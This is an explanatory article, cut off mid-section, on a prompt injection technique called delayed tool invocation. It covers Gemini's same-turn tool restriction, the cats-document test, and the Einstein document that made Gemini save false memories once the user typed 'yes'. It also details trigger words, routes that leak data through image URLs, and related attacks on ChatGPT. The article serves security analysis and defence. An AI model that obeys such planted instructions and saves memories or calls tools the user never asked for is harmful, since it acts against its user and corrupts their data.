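# Delayed tool invocation against Gemini's saved-information memory

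## Gemini's memory, its tools and injected instructions

Delayed tool invocation is a technique for getting an AI assistant to carry out instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document, email or web page. The hidden text tells the assistant to wait for a later event, such as the user typing "yes", before acting. The security researcher Johann Rehberger named the technique, and in February 2025 he published a demonstration against Gemini, Google's AI assistant, in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, on his blog Embrace The Red. After Gemini had summarized a document he had prepared, a one-word reply from the user led it to store false facts about that user in its long-term memory. Google rated the risk as low in likelihood and low in impact, which Rehberger thought too lenient.

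He did everything through text that Gemini reads, and needed no stolen password or access to Google's servers. This section therefore starts with how that text is put together.

### Context and turns

Gemini's answers come from a large language model, a program that takes in a text and writes a continuation of it. The model keeps nothing from one answer to the next, so each time the user sends a message, other software combines everything the model should take into account into a single text, the context. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), lists what the context contains: the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the conversation so far, the user's new message, and any data the assistant has retrieved. The conversation includes the model's earlier replies, so the model processes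 them in the same way as the user's messages.

A turn is one user message and everything Gemini does to answer it. A turn can take several steps. For example, if the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the model first requests the email, other software fetches it and adds it to the context, and the model then runs again and writes the summary.

Text that has entered the context normally stays there for later turns. Google warns on its help pages that if a user switches off Personal Intelligence, the feature that tailors answers to personal data, in the middle of a chat, Gemini can still use the earlier parts of that chat as context. For temporary chats, which it does not add to the user's history, Google uses the last 24 hours of the chat as context for its answers, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the answers published with it. So if Gemini summarizes a document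 in the first turn, the document and the summary are usually both still in the context in the second, even if the user has moved on to something else.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Some of the context ought to direct the model, namely the system prompt and the user's requests. The rest is material to work on. A person who summarizes a letter has no trouble with the difference: if the letter contains the sentence "call me tomorrow", the summary mentions a request for a call, and the summarizer does not pick up the phone. For a language model the difference is much less secure, because both sorts of text arrive in the same form and in the same sequence. Shi and colleagues write the step at which an attack succeeds or fails like this:

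$$y = M(\text{combine}(x_{user},\ d_{priv},\ x_{adv}))$$

$M$ is the model and $y$ is its output. $x_{user}$ is the user's request, $d_{priv}$ is private data that happens to be in the context, and $x_{adv}$ is text that an attacker has planted in a source the assistant retrieves. The "combine" step matters because it merges the three inputs into one text before the model processes them.

Developers can put markers around retrieved text and train the model to give it less authority. This helps, but the model learns only a tendency, which can fail on wording that the training did not cover. Shi and colleagues state that current models "do not perfectly distinguish" instructions from data, and they report an academic consensus that training alone cannot fully solve the problem. The problem also persists as models improve. In some of their tests, models that were better at following instructions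 were also easier to attack, which makes sense if they are also better at following instructions they should ignore.

In SQL injection, an older attack, an attacker types database commands into a field on a website, and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this because a database can accept the command and the user's input through separate channels. Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, points out that developers have no comparably precise guidance for language models, and that prompt injection has no deterministic fix, meaning one that works every time. Developers can, however, put ordinary software around the model that refuses certain actions whatever the model writes. This guard does not depend on the model's judgement, but someone has to choose the right moments for it to apply.

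### Indirect prompt injection

Untrusted content is text that someone other than the user may have written, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The term describes where the text comes from, not its quality, so a colleague's honest memo is untrusted content. A file that the user uploads is also untrusted, because the user may have got it from anywhere.

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in untrusted content that the model follows as if the user had given it. For example, someone could circulate meeting minutes containing a line, in white text on a white background, that tells any AI assistant summarizing the file to finish with a limerick about cats. People reading the minutes wouldn't see the line, but a user who asks an assistant for a summary may get the limerick as well.

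The injection is called "indirect" because the user doesn't type the malicious instruction. According to Rehberger's paper, the security company Preamble discovered prompt injection and reported it to OpenAI in May 2022, the programmer Simon Willison named it later that year, and Kai Greshake and colleagues then described the indirect form. Google similarly warns its customers in *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* that an attacker may share malicious content with a user, who then refers to it in a prompt without knowing what it contains. If Gemini detects something suspicious, the user may see a warning, and may get an answer that leaves out the suspicious part or no answer at all.

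In the setting that Shi and colleagues study, the attacker controls only some outside source that the assistant may retrieve. The attacker cannot write the user's request and does not know what private data the context contains, though a good guess about the user's habits helps. In their example, a user regularly asks Gemini to summarize and categorize unread emails. An attacker who knows this sends an email containing instructions. When the user makes the usual request, Gemini retrieves the new messages and, if the injection works, forwards the user's private emails to the attacker. Shi and colleagues tested the model by itself, and they note that the Gemini which customers use has further safeguards.

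### Tool calls

An unwanted limerick does no harm because the assistant only wrote text. Forwarding emails requires a tool call, which is a request by the model for outside software to do something. The model writes the request in a fixed format, and the software recognizes the format, carries out the request, and usually returns the result to the context. An attacker can therefore make the assistant act by getting it to write the right text. Shi and colleagues accordingly count an attack as successful only if the model's output contains the attacker's chosen call, correctly formatted and with the private data in it.

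How much harm an injected call can do depends on the tool. According to Google's privacy pages, Gemini can look up private data in the user's emails and photos. It can also place phone calls, send messages, edit shared content and control shared devices, all of which change something outside the conversation, possibly where other people will notice. Gemini can also consult public information from Google Flights and Google Hotels, where an unwanted search does the user almost no harm.

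Rehberger's paper gives an example of the damage possible when an assistant's tools can make changes. ChatGPT once offered a plugin called "Chat with Code" that could act on a user's GitHub account. If a user had ChatGPT visit a malicious web page, instructions on the page could cause the plugin to make the user's private code repositories public. OpenAI removed the plugin.

Rehberger counts data retrieval among the sensitive operations because it can be the first half of a theft, even though nothing has left the account when the assistant has only opened an email. In a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw found in February 2024, a phishing email caused Copilot to search the user's inbox and put what it found, invisibly, into a link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

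Saving a fact to Gemini's memory is also a tool call. It changes the text that the model will read in future conversations, though it doesn't send or reveal anything. Google appears to have treated it as sensitive, because Rehberger observed that Gemini generally did not make certain sensitive calls while processing untrusted content, and that this restriction seemed to cover the memory tool.

### Saved information in February 2025

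Google introduced the feature as "Saved info" on 19 November 2024. At first it was available only in English and only to subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid version of the assistant, as The Decoder reported in *Google's Gemini chatbot will now remember your interests and adjust its answers* (2024). Google's help page from that period, *Save info & preferences in Gemini Apps*, also says that the feature did not work with work or school accounts or in Gemini Live, the spoken mode. Rehberger subscribed for a month to examine it.

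Each entry in Gemini's saved information is a short sentence in ordinary language. Google's examples are two facts, that the user doesn't own a car and that the user is an English teacher, and one standing instruction, to give vegetarian recipes every time. Because the same list can hold both facts and instructions, someone who gets an entry into it may be able to influence how Gemini answers as well as the facts about the user that it relies on.

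Users could add an entry on a settings page or ask Gemini in a chat to remember something. The model made the memory write only in the second case, where it had to judge from everything in its context whether the user had asked for a save. Google blocked some entries when its systems detected a possible breach of its terms of service, but a check of that kind is aimed at prohibited material, so a made-up age or hobby would presumably pass.

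Once saved, an entry applied to every new chat by default, according to Android Authority's *Gemini will now also remember free users' preferences* (2025), published when the feature spread beyond subscribers. Rehberger writes that ChatGPT, which has a similar memory, adds stored memories to the context of each future conversation. Gemini's behaviour fits the same design. If it does work this way, a stored entry is one of the few things that can carry text from one conversation into later ones.

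When Gemini saved a memory, it showed a notice with a link to the saved-information page, where the user could read, edit or delete each entry or turn the whole feature off. When an answer drew on an entry, Gemini usually showed the label "Your saved info" among the sources at the bottom, although Google cautioned that the label could occasionally appear by mistake. Gemini did not ask for permission before saving, and Rehberger recommended that Google require the user's explicit confirmation. OpenAI's ChatGPT also saved new memories without asking the user first.

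### What the feature has become

Saved information was initially restricted to paid accounts, but it began to reach free accounts on 28 February 2025, the same month as Rehberger's post. The current version of Google's help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, lists only being signed in and at least 18 as requirements, with no mention of a subscription. The example entries are unchanged, and users can still ask Gemini in a chat to remember something.

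Google has changed the feature's name more than its function. It calls the feature "Instructions for Gemini" in its privacy notice, or "Saved info" in some regions, and lists the entries under "Personal context" on the help page just mentioned. Google keeps the entries until the user deletes them.

Gemini now also forms memories from past chats without the user asking it to. This began as a separate feature at almost the same time as Rehberger's demonstration. On 13 February 2025, Citron (2025) announced in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* that Gemini could draw on earlier conversations when answering. That August, Google switched on personalization from past chats by default, starting in selected countries (*Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*). It has since brought the feature to Britain, where users can also import memories from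 other AI apps (*Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*). Google now calls this feature Memory. It builds a profile of the user from past conversations, so that someone who once mentioned being lactose intolerant, for example, stops getting suggestions with milk in them (Engadget, *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*). Memory depends on another setting, Keep Activity, which stores the user's chats and is on by default for adults with personal accounts. Turning Memory off stops Gemini from adding new facts but does not delete the old ones.

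For a long time, users had no single list of what Gemini had inferred about them. In November 2026, Google began to release Memory summary, which sorts these details into categories such as work, relationships and interests, lets users rewrite or delete any line, and keeps a history of changes. It is officially available to adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found that it worked on a free account outside the country, in a browser but not in the mobile app.

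Rehberger's attack involved only saved information, which is filled differently from Memory. Each entry in saved information comes from an identifiable act, either the user typing it or a memory write that Google's software can allow or block. Memory draws its insights from stored chats, including the files and web pages the user has shared with Gemini, even those written by other people.

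## Google's rule on tool calls and the turn it left uncovered

Rehberger's attack on Gemini's memory relied on a gap he had found more than a year earlier, in November 2023, when the assistant was still called Bard. Google had recently given Bard tools, which it called "Extensions". Bard could now look up YouTube videos, flights and hotels, and the Workspace Extension let it read the user's Gmail, Docs and Drive. As a result, private data and text written by strangers could end up in the same context. Rehberger immediately checked whether Bard would follow injected instructions. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how he asked it to summarize some of his older YouTube videos and then ran a test with Google Docs, in which Bard followed the instructions he had put there.

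### The confused deputy

Rehberger next wanted to know whether an injection could also make Bard use its Extensions. This would be a case of the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program that acts for someone and has permissions that outsiders lack. It is confused when an outsider gets it to use those permissions for the outsider's purposes. The sender of an email cannot open the recipient's Drive, but the recipient's assistant can, and if it follows instructions in the email, the sender is in effect using the recipient's access. No password check or file permission fails, because the assistant is allowed to read those files.

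Rehberger had already shown the problem in ChatGPT. Besides the "Chat with Code" case, he had used an injection to steal a user's email through the Zapier plugin. According to Rehberger, the fix was to ask for the user's confirmation before the plugin sent an email. OpenAI later replaced plugins with AI Actions and left this protection to their developers, who can mark an action as consequential so that ChatGPT has to ask the user first.

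### Which Extensions an injection could reach

Bard behaved differently in the tests Rehberger describes in *Google Gemini*, an early 2024 post on Embrace The Red. He injected instructions through material he asked Bard to process, such as an image. In one test, Bard called four Extensions in a single turn, including Flights and Hotels. He also got it to call the YouTube Extension, but it never called the Workspace Extension in these tests.

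Rehberger concluded that Google restricts Gemini to calling only some tools in the same turn that untrusted content enters the context. The Extensions that ran gave no access to personal information, while the one that did not run would have given access to the user's mail and files. He thought Google had foreseen the threat, and he called the restriction an interesting approach that other vendors had not yet adopted.

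Rehberger inferred this same-turn rule from Gemini's behavior. He cites no published Google specification and does not say how many times he tried. Taken alone, his first tests could also mean that the model was less likely to call the Workspace Extension that day, or that Google allowed the call only when the user asked for it. His next experiment makes the second explanation unlikely, because Gemini called the Workspace Extension without the user asking. The experiment does not show whether ordinary software enforced the rule or the model had learned it in training. Writing on Embrace The Red in 2025, he still qualified the rule with "generally".

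### The rule as a condition

It helps to write the rule down exactly, because the gap is then easy to see. Let $c$ be a tool call that the model requests and $t$ the turn in which it does so. Then

$$\text{blocked}(c, t) \iff S(c) \land U(t)$$

where $S(c)$ is true if the call uses a sensitive tool and $U(t)$ is true if untrusted content has arrived in turn $t$. Both parts have to be true for the rule to block the call. A hotel search goes through because $S(c)$ is false. A search of the user's files goes through if nothing untrusted has arrived in that turn, because $U(t)$ is false.

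"Has arrived" is meant literally. Gemini has to fetch an email before it can summarize it, presumably with the Workspace Extension itself, and that call is allowed because nothing untrusted has come in yet. The rule can only apply to calls that the model requests once the email's text is in its context.

Suppose that the email contains an instruction to search the user's Drive. The table follows that search over two turns.

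| | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| What the user does | asks for a summary of the email | asks for something else |
| Is the tool sensitive? | yes | yes |
| Has untrusted content arrived in this turn? | yes | no |
| Is the planted text in the context? | yes | yes |
| What the rule does with the injected search | blocks it | allows it |

Google's rule protects against planted text only in the turn when the text arrives, but the text stays in the context and remains dangerous in the next turn. An attacker therefore only needs an instruction that the model won't act on until the second turn.

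Google has not explained why the restriction ended with the turn, but there is an obvious practical reason. People often want to follow up on a summary they have just read. Someone might ask Gemini to find the contract that a colleague's email mentions, which requires searching their own files while the email is still in the context. A rule that applied for as long as untrusted content stayed in the context would interfere with such requests (a later section covers the stricter rules). The same-turn rule in effect treats the user's next message as a sign that the user is back in control. That is a reasonable guess, but the message doesn't show whether the user wanted a particular tool call, and Rehberger asked whether Gemini would make one that the user had not "explicitly and knowingly" authorized.

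A conditional injection gets around the rule only if its condition is something that happens in a later turn. Rehberger describes injections against Microsoft 365 Copilot that take effect only for a particular reader, for instance when the chief executive opens the email. Copilot has access to the user's name and job title, so the model can check such a condition as soon as it reads the email. In Gemini, a sensitive call that depended on this kind of condition would come in the same turn as the email, so the rule would block it.

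### The email and the document about cats

Rehberger called planted triggers a rather obvious technique and did not claim to have invented them. He wanted to find out whether one could set off the Workspace Extension. He wrote a long email with the planted text in its body and chose a private Google Doc about cats as his target.

The planted text presented what came before it as preamble, so that Gemini would treat the planted part as the real content of the email and repeat it in its answer. The part to be repeated was an instruction for the user's next request: use the Workspace Extension to find the document about cats, and print what it says.

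In the first turn, the user asked Gemini about the email. Gemini read it and answered without making a forbidden call. The instruction did not require one yet, so the rule had nothing to block. In the second turn, the user sent another request. Gemini called the Workspace Extension, found the document and brought its text into the chat, though the user had not asked for it.

Any new request from the user would satisfy the trigger, so in the cats test the attacker only had to assume that the user would ask Gemini about the email and then keep talking to it. Rehberger notes that an attacker could also choose particular words as the trigger.

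Gemini repeated the instruction in its first answer, so the context of the second turn probably held it twice, in the email and in Gemini's reply. Rehberger did not test which copy mattered. The repetition also gave the user a chance to notice the instruction on the screen, though Rehberger says only that the victim might or might not spot it. Many people would presumably skim past an odd sentence at the end of a summary, and someone who did read it would need to realize that it concerned their next message.

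The experiment is a single demonstration recorded on video. One unrequested call in the second turn is enough to show that the gap existed and that the Workspace Extension was not safe from injected instructions. The experiment has no success rate, so it doesn't show how reliably an attacker could have used the gap.

### Why the harm was limited

At the end of the test, the text of a private document was in the chat, where only the user, who already had access to the document, could read it. To steal the text, an attacker would have needed a way to get it out of the chat, and Google had recently closed the known one.

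Rehberger had found that route with Kai Greshake and Joseph Thacker, and Willison summarizes it in *Hacking Google Bard*. The attacker shared a Google Doc containing instructions that told Bard to encode data from earlier in the conversation in a web address and present that address as the location of an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, the request sent the data to the attacker's server, without the user having to click on anything. Google already limited images to addresses on its own google.com domain, but anyone can run a small program at such an address through Google's Apps Script service, so the attacker could collect the data there. Google said it had fixed the problem.

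With that route closed, Rehberger judged that the delayed call had limited impact for the time being. He had reported the behaviour and the way around the rule to Google in November 2023. Google confirmed it was tracking the issue, but when he published a few months later, he still did not know what it planned to do. The trade publication Techzine later wrote that Google took no further steps against delayed tool calls because there was no longer a known way to get the data out.

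That approach makes sense only if attackers have no way to get data out, and the evidence on this is mixed. WithSecure's *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin*, which describes another attack on Gemini, found that Google had blocked every technique the testers knew for leaking data automatically or with a single click. Their attack worked only if the user believed a message that Gemini passed on and followed its instructions. However, Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a route that the restrictions on images and links did not cover. An injected prompt could get Gemini to open a web address containing the user's saved information and location, which sent both to the attacker. Tenable rated the flaw high severity. Google's products also account for five of the eleven systems in which Rehberger lists finding image leaks. For one of them, Google AI Studio, he records a possible regression,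 meaning that a leak may have returned after a fix.

In the same Embrace The Red post, Rehberger predicted that the technique's impact would be high if someone found a new way to leak data or if Google added an Extension that could write. A tool that can write may do damage without leaking data, so blocking leaks does not protect against it. He had no such tool to try in the November 2023 tests. Saved information later gave Gemini one, and the February 2025 memory attack used it.

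### The technique in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, now has a separate entry for delayed instructions in *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and a standard reference work. *ATLAS* sorts techniques by the attacker's aim and illustrates them with case studies. MITRE also wants defenders to rehearse attacks. The first practice scenarios from its Secure AI project included prompt injection against organizations' chatbots (MITRE, 2026).

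The entry, AML.T0094, is called "Delay Execution of LLM Instructions". MITRE added it in November 2025, about 21 months after Rehberger's post, and last changed it in May 2026. In the July 2026 release, the definition covers "instructions to be followed by the AI system in response to a future event". The event can be a keyword or the next interaction, and the attacker aims to avoid detection or get around controls on the system. This is somewhat broader than Rehberger's delayed tool invocation, since the delayed instruction does not need to involve a tool. The entry also describes a control like Google's and presents delay as one way to bypass it.

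That description is slightly off in saying that the controls apply during "a conversation turn that has untrusted data in context". Read literally, that would include the second turn of the cats experiment, because the email was still in the context, and the delay would have achieved nothing. The experiment's case study, AML.CS0038, is more exact. It says the control applied in the turn in which untrusted data *enters* the context, so the second turn was not covered.

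MITRE's case study divides the experiment into six steps. The researcher writes the prompt and puts it in a long email to the victim, and Gemini processes it when the user asks about the email. The fourth step is the delay, which MITRE classifies as defence evasion. The fifth is the Workspace call, which it classifies as privilege escalation. That fits the confused deputy idea, since the attacker can use the permissions of the user's assistant. The last step is collection, when the document's text enters the chat. MITRE lists no step for getting the data out, whereas its case study of an attack through Atlassian's Jira ends with researchers having an assistant post details of other support tickets where they could read them.

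Another of its case studies shows that the same-turn rule did make this kind of attack harder. Rehberger also planted false memories in ChatGPT through a shared Google Doc, and ChatGPT saved them as soon as it read the document. Against Gemini, he needed an extra step and another message from the user.

MITRE classifies its case study of the cats experiment as an exercise, not an incident, and rates the technique "Demonstrated". It reserves "Realized" for techniques such as generating malicious commands with a language model, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 has done in its malware. The ratings suggest that, as of July 2026, MITRE had no case of a criminal or a state using delayed instructions. The case study is dated February 2024, which appears to be the date of Rehberger's post, since he had reported the bypass the previous November.

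The catalogue's advice, AML.M0030, recommends restricting tool calls once untrusted data enters the context, either by blocking automatic calls or by asking the user to confirm them. It also suggests always asking before actions with serious consequences, and it does not limit these restrictions to one turn. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, repeats the definition in MITRE's *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions* but does not yet list any artifacts for the technique. Artifacts are the entries that connect an attack to possible countermeasures.

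## How a summarized document planted a memory

In the February 2025 demonstration, Rehberger applied the two-turn method from the cats experiment to the memory tool. He replaced the cats email's broad trigger with a few short words and had Gemini ask a question that would lead the user to type one of them.

### The first turn

Rehberger put a short passage of instructions at the top of an otherwise ordinary document about Albert Einstein. Acting as the victim, he uploaded the document to Gemini and asked for a summary. Gemini's context then held the system prompt, his request and the whole document, including the instructions.

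The instructions told Gemini to include a conditional sentence at the end of its summary, saying that if the user then typed "yes", "sure" or "no", Gemini should save certain facts about the user as a memory. On the next line, Gemini was to offer more about Einstein and ask whether the user was interested.

Gemini complied. The user saw a normal summary, then the conditional sentence, then the question. The document had arrived in the same turn, but the same-turn rule blocked nothing because Gemini had written text without calling the memory tool.

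### The second turn

Rehberger typed "yes". The context now also contained this message and Gemini's summary, which had the conditional sentence near its end. No untrusted content had arrived in the new turn. Gemini saved to memory what the document had specified: a nickname, an age of 102, a fondness for ice cream and cookies, and the belief that the earth is flat.

Rehberger then found the planted facts in his saved information. He also asked Gemini about his age to show that the whole attack worked. The saved entries are stronger evidence than Gemini's answer, because the settings page shows what Google has stored for the account. The answer shows that Gemini recalled the entry from memory only if he asked in a new chat, since the number was still in the document and summary in the old one. In his text on Embrace The Red, he does not specify which chat he used. For an earlier attack, described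 in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, he showed the assistant using the planted memory in a new conversation. Gemini applied saved information to new chats by default, so it would probably have used the false facts there too.

### Why the instruction went through the summary

As in the cats experiment, Rehberger had Gemini repeat the instruction, although it would have stayed in the context anyway. Repeating it in the summary put a copy directly before the user's reply and made text from an outside document part of Gemini's own answer.

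This could matter because developers label each part of the context by its source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a model is meant to trust and continue text labelled as its own output, and to use tool results as information without obeying them.

They also measured how well models follow this scheme. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each label in turn and trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to predict the label from the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied it to real users' messages that they had relabelled as tool output. In the four models they tested, the probe still rated this text, on average, 76 to 88 percent likely to be a user's. The models apparently identified the source mostly by how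 the text sounded.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues planted text that imitated a model's private reasoning. Models often acted on it as if it were their own. When the researchers rephrased the same arguments in a different style, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

These attacks had to overcome a label that gave the true source. Rehberger's attack did not have to in the second turn, because Gemini itself had written the sentence in the summary, so it had both the label and the position of the assistant's own words. This is a plausible reason for sending the instruction through the summary, but Ye and colleagues tested neither Gemini nor summaries.

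The repetition may also have been unnecessary. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini with instructions planted in calendar invitations and similar shared material. The instructions told Gemini to wait for a keyword and did not ask it to repeat them to the user, yet Gemini still acted when the keyword came. So a delayed instruction can work from where the attacker planted it, at least with some tools. Nobody has published a version of the Einstein test without the repetition, which would show whether this is also true of the memory tool.

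### The question and the trigger words

After reading a summary, a user may close the chat or ask about something else in words an attacker cannot predict. The closing question makes the next message much easier to guess, because it offers unusual material on Einstein to someone who has just shown an interest in him, and the natural reply is a single word. Rehberger calls the attack partly social engineering, meaning it works by manipulating a person. He thought getting the user to continue the conversation was "probably not that difficult".

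A one-word reply also leaves more for the model to infer. A message asking what Einstein did in 1905 would have contained its own request, but the meaning of "yes" depends on what it answers. In this chat, it could have answered either the question about Einstein or the conditional sentence just above that question. The user would have had the question in mind, but Gemini acted on the conditional sentence.

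The trigger words "yes", "sure" and "no" cover most of the short answers people give to such an offer. Because "no" was included, even a user who declined the offer could set off the save. A user could avoid it only by ignoring the offer or answering in some other way, and even then Gemini might count "yes, please" as a "yes". The trigger also had no stated expiry, so a "yes" to a later question in the same chat might have worked too.

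The inclusion of "no" indicates that Rehberger meant the word as a signal, whatever the user meant by it, since a user who types "no" is not agreeing to save a false age. However, he reports typing only "yes", so his demonstration does not show whether "no" works.

Several of the attacks by Nassi and colleagues waited for "thanks", "thank you", "sure" or "great", which people often type unprompted at the end of an exchange. Two others accepted any English word of more than two letters, so almost any message would trigger them, much as in the cats experiment. Rehberger's list is narrower, but he made up for this by having Gemini ask for the word.

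### What the user could see

Before typing anything, the user could read the conditional sentence in plain English between the summary and the question, including the trigger words and every fact that Gemini was to store. Rehberger describes this request in the summary as covert, and Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini's long-term memory* calls it hidden, but neither word fits because it was visible on the screen.

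The original passage was easier to overlook, since people often ask for a summary to avoid reading the document. Rehberger doesn't mention disguising the passage, for example with white text.

After the save, Gemini displayed its usual notice, which would look odd to a user who had only asked to hear more about Einstein. That user could have deleted the entries at once. The false facts would last only if the user missed the sentence and then missed or ignored the notice.

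That could easily happen, but Rehberger played the user himself and knew what the document contained, so his demonstration doesn't show how many people would notice. The visible sentence is a weakness of this version, not of delayed triggers in general. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* describes later attacks that put the instruction in a language the user doesn't know or in a part of the message that the assistant doesn't read aloud, followed by a harmless question.

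### Whether Gemini "thinks" the user asked

Rehberger explains the second turn by saying that Gemini incorrectly "thinks" (his quotation marks) the user explicitly wants the tool call. "Thinks" can mean several things, which lead to different expectations about what would happen if the user typed "no".

Gemini may have treated "yes" as consent to the save. That would be an understandable mistake, because if an assistant openly asks whether it should remember that the user is a vegetarian, a reply of "yes" makes the save legitimate. Only the assistant's question differs from Rehberger's chat. But consent cannot explain a save after "no", so if this explanation is right, "no" should be the one of Rehberger's three trigger words that fails.

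Alternatively, Gemini may have mistaken the conditional sentence for a standing order from the user, with the typed word as its trigger. In that case "no" should work as well as "yes". There is some reason to take this possibility seriously, because the conditional sentence gave the planted facts in the first person, as if the user were talking, even though it was part of Gemini's reply.

Ye and colleagues also found that this kind of confusion predicts whether an attack will succeed. They put one fixed command to steal a file into 212 different framings, some of which claimed that the command came from the user. They hid these in web pages and had an AI agent summarize the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2 percent of the time in the group where the command scored least like a user's text on the probe, and 70 percent of the time in the group where it scored most like a user's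 text. The probe therefore gives researchers a way to measure whether a model "thinks the user asked." Measuring this in Gemini would require access to the model's internal state, which Google does not give to outsiders.

There may have been no mistaken belief. In the first turn, before the user had replied, Gemini followed the document's instructions about how to end the summary, so it did not need a "yes" to act on an outsider's text. The "yes" may have been necessary only because Google's software withheld memory writes during the first turn but not the second. "Gemini thinks the user asked" would then describe the whole product, whose software allowed the call because the newest message came from the user.

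This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because Google could have trained the model to be cautious about memory writes in particular while still following a document's formatting instructions when summarizing it.

### A restriction on tools or training to resist

Accounts differ on the safeguard that Rehberger got around. He and Techzine describe a restriction on tools. Fudzilla, a technology news site that quotes Ars Technica's coverage of the attack, writes that Google had trained Gemini to resist indirect prompts that change long-term memory without the user's explicit approval.

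Rehberger's wording doesn't make clear how Google did this, but the usual way to restrict tools is a fixed check in the software around the model. Rewording a request can overcome a tendency the model has learned, but not a check of this kind. The table lists the results expected under each explanation for some variations on the Einstein test, assuming the software check is the same-turn rule.

| Variation | If software blocks the call | If the model has learned to resist |
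|---|---|---|
| The document asks for the save immediately, in many different wordings | Every attempt fails | Most attempts fail, but some wordings succeed |
| The user types "no" | Works about as well as "yes" | Works less well, because "no" does not look like approval |
| The user types "yes" and uploads a second, harmless document | Fails, because untrusted content has arrived again | Works about as well as before |

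The predictions in the second row are the least certain, because even with a software check the model has to follow the planted instruction, and it might do so less readily after "no". The first and third rows would better distinguish the two accounts. The table omits Rehberger's published run, a single "yes" with nothing attached, because both accounts predict that it can succeed.

His work on ChatGPT shows why a successful delayed attack is weak evidence about how the guard works. When he planted instructions on a web page, ChatGPT at first would not save memories from it, although it had saved them from images and a connected Google Doc. He suspected a security control that disabled tools once the page was in the chat. Then, at least two or three times, he got ChatGPT to save a memory in the same turn by adding a request for an image to the page's instructions. A fixed block would have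 prevented this, so he concluded that the guard might exist only in the model. He also guessed that OpenAI might be using a second model to check for instructions.

Delayed instructions got past this softer guard too. Rehberger reports in the same Embrace The Red post that they worked on ChatGPT a few times but were "flaky". In a follow-up on the same blog, *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, he found wordings that almost always made ChatGPT add or delete memories as soon as it had read a page. Repeated attempts with new wordings had shown that OpenAI's guard was not fixed. He has published no such series of attempts on Gemini's memory tool.

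Google has also described a method that fits neither account. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*, which Google published after the demonstration, explains that the company adds reminders around the content to keep the model on the user's task and make it ignore hostile instructions. The table's predictions for training would mostly apply to these reminders too, since both work through the model's judgement. The reminders are less likely to explain what happened in February 2025. Nassi and colleagues, who reported their own attacks to Google that month, say the measures in Google's description were either ineffective or not yet in place during their study.

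A restriction on tools is somewhat better supported than training, the other main explanation. In Rehberger's first tests, injected text could invoke the harmless Extensions but not Workspace, and a fixed list of sensitive tools would produce this division. Training could too, if the examples had focused on private data. Those tests were also more than a year old by then and involved a different tool. For the memory tool, Rehberger writes only that the restriction "appears" to apply.

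MITRE's catalogue definition also describes such a restriction, but its example closely follows Rehberger's cats email, so it does not independently confirm his account. Google may have used both kinds of guard at once, in which case the delay got past both.

### One demonstration

The evidence for the memory attack is Rehberger's post, which includes screenshots and an embedded video. It is enough to show that the attack could work. An accidental save is a poor explanation because a random tool call would be unlikely to store the exact facts listed in the document, though Rehberger noticed that ChatGPT sometimes calls tools at random. Google's low risk rating was not a denial that the save had happened.

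Rehberger does not report a success rate, how many attempts he made, or how many wordings he discarded before he found one that worked. The attack might have succeeded every time or only occasionally, as it did on ChatGPT.

He also reports no comparison run, such as one with the same document and summary request but an instruction to save the facts immediately. That would show whether the delay was necessary. His remark that the restriction seemed to cover the memory tool suggests that he had tried an immediate save and failed, but he presents no such attempt. His earlier tests with the Workspace Extension make it likely that the delay mattered, though he gave no counts for those either.

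The post doesn't name the model, either. Google's assistants used several models in this period, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, according to Nassi and colleagues. If the guard was a learned tendency, its strength could have varied between models, so failing to repeat the attack on a different model would prove little.

Nassi and colleagues include the memory attack in their overview of attacks on Gemini for completeness and credit it to Rehberger, but they did not replicate it. Their own attacks make his result more believable, since they also used planted trigger words to make Gemini call tools, such as those for a user's calendar and home devices. *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the case as a hazard because researchers had demonstrated it only in controlled conditions. An AI system generated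 that assessment, so it adds little to the evidence.

### Details from ChatGPT in the press reports

Some press accounts of the Gemini attack include details from Rehberger's earlier work on ChatGPT. Fudzilla, for instance, reports that Gemini stored the claim that the user lives in the Matrix, the simulated world of the 1999 film. The Einstein document did not contain this claim. Techzine correctly attributes it to ChatGPT, which had also stored that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

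The two demonstrations are easy to confuse because Rehberger reused his false facts. The false age and the belief in a flat earth appear in both, and he had also used the fondness for ice cream and cookies when testing ChatGPT's browsing tool. But ChatGPT saved the Matrix memories without waiting for a trigger word, so that demonstration isn't evidence that a delayed trigger works.

Techzine also recounts a more serious attack on ChatGPT's macOS app, in which the planted memories contained instructions to send every user message and reply to an outside website. In the Gemini demonstration, Rehberger planted four statements about the user and no instructions, and no data left the chat.

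The OECD entry and Techzine both call the change to Gemini's memory permanent, although the user could delete the entries at any time.

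## Google's low-risk assessment and the case against it

Google accepted that the memory attack worked. It disagreed with Rehberger about how much the attack mattered.

Rehberger told Google about delayed tool invocation in November 2023, after the cats experiment. He reported the memory case in December 2024 and published it in February 2025. By his account on Embrace The Red, Google assessed the problem as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact. According to the ticket, the product team might still decide to fix it.

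### What the rating means

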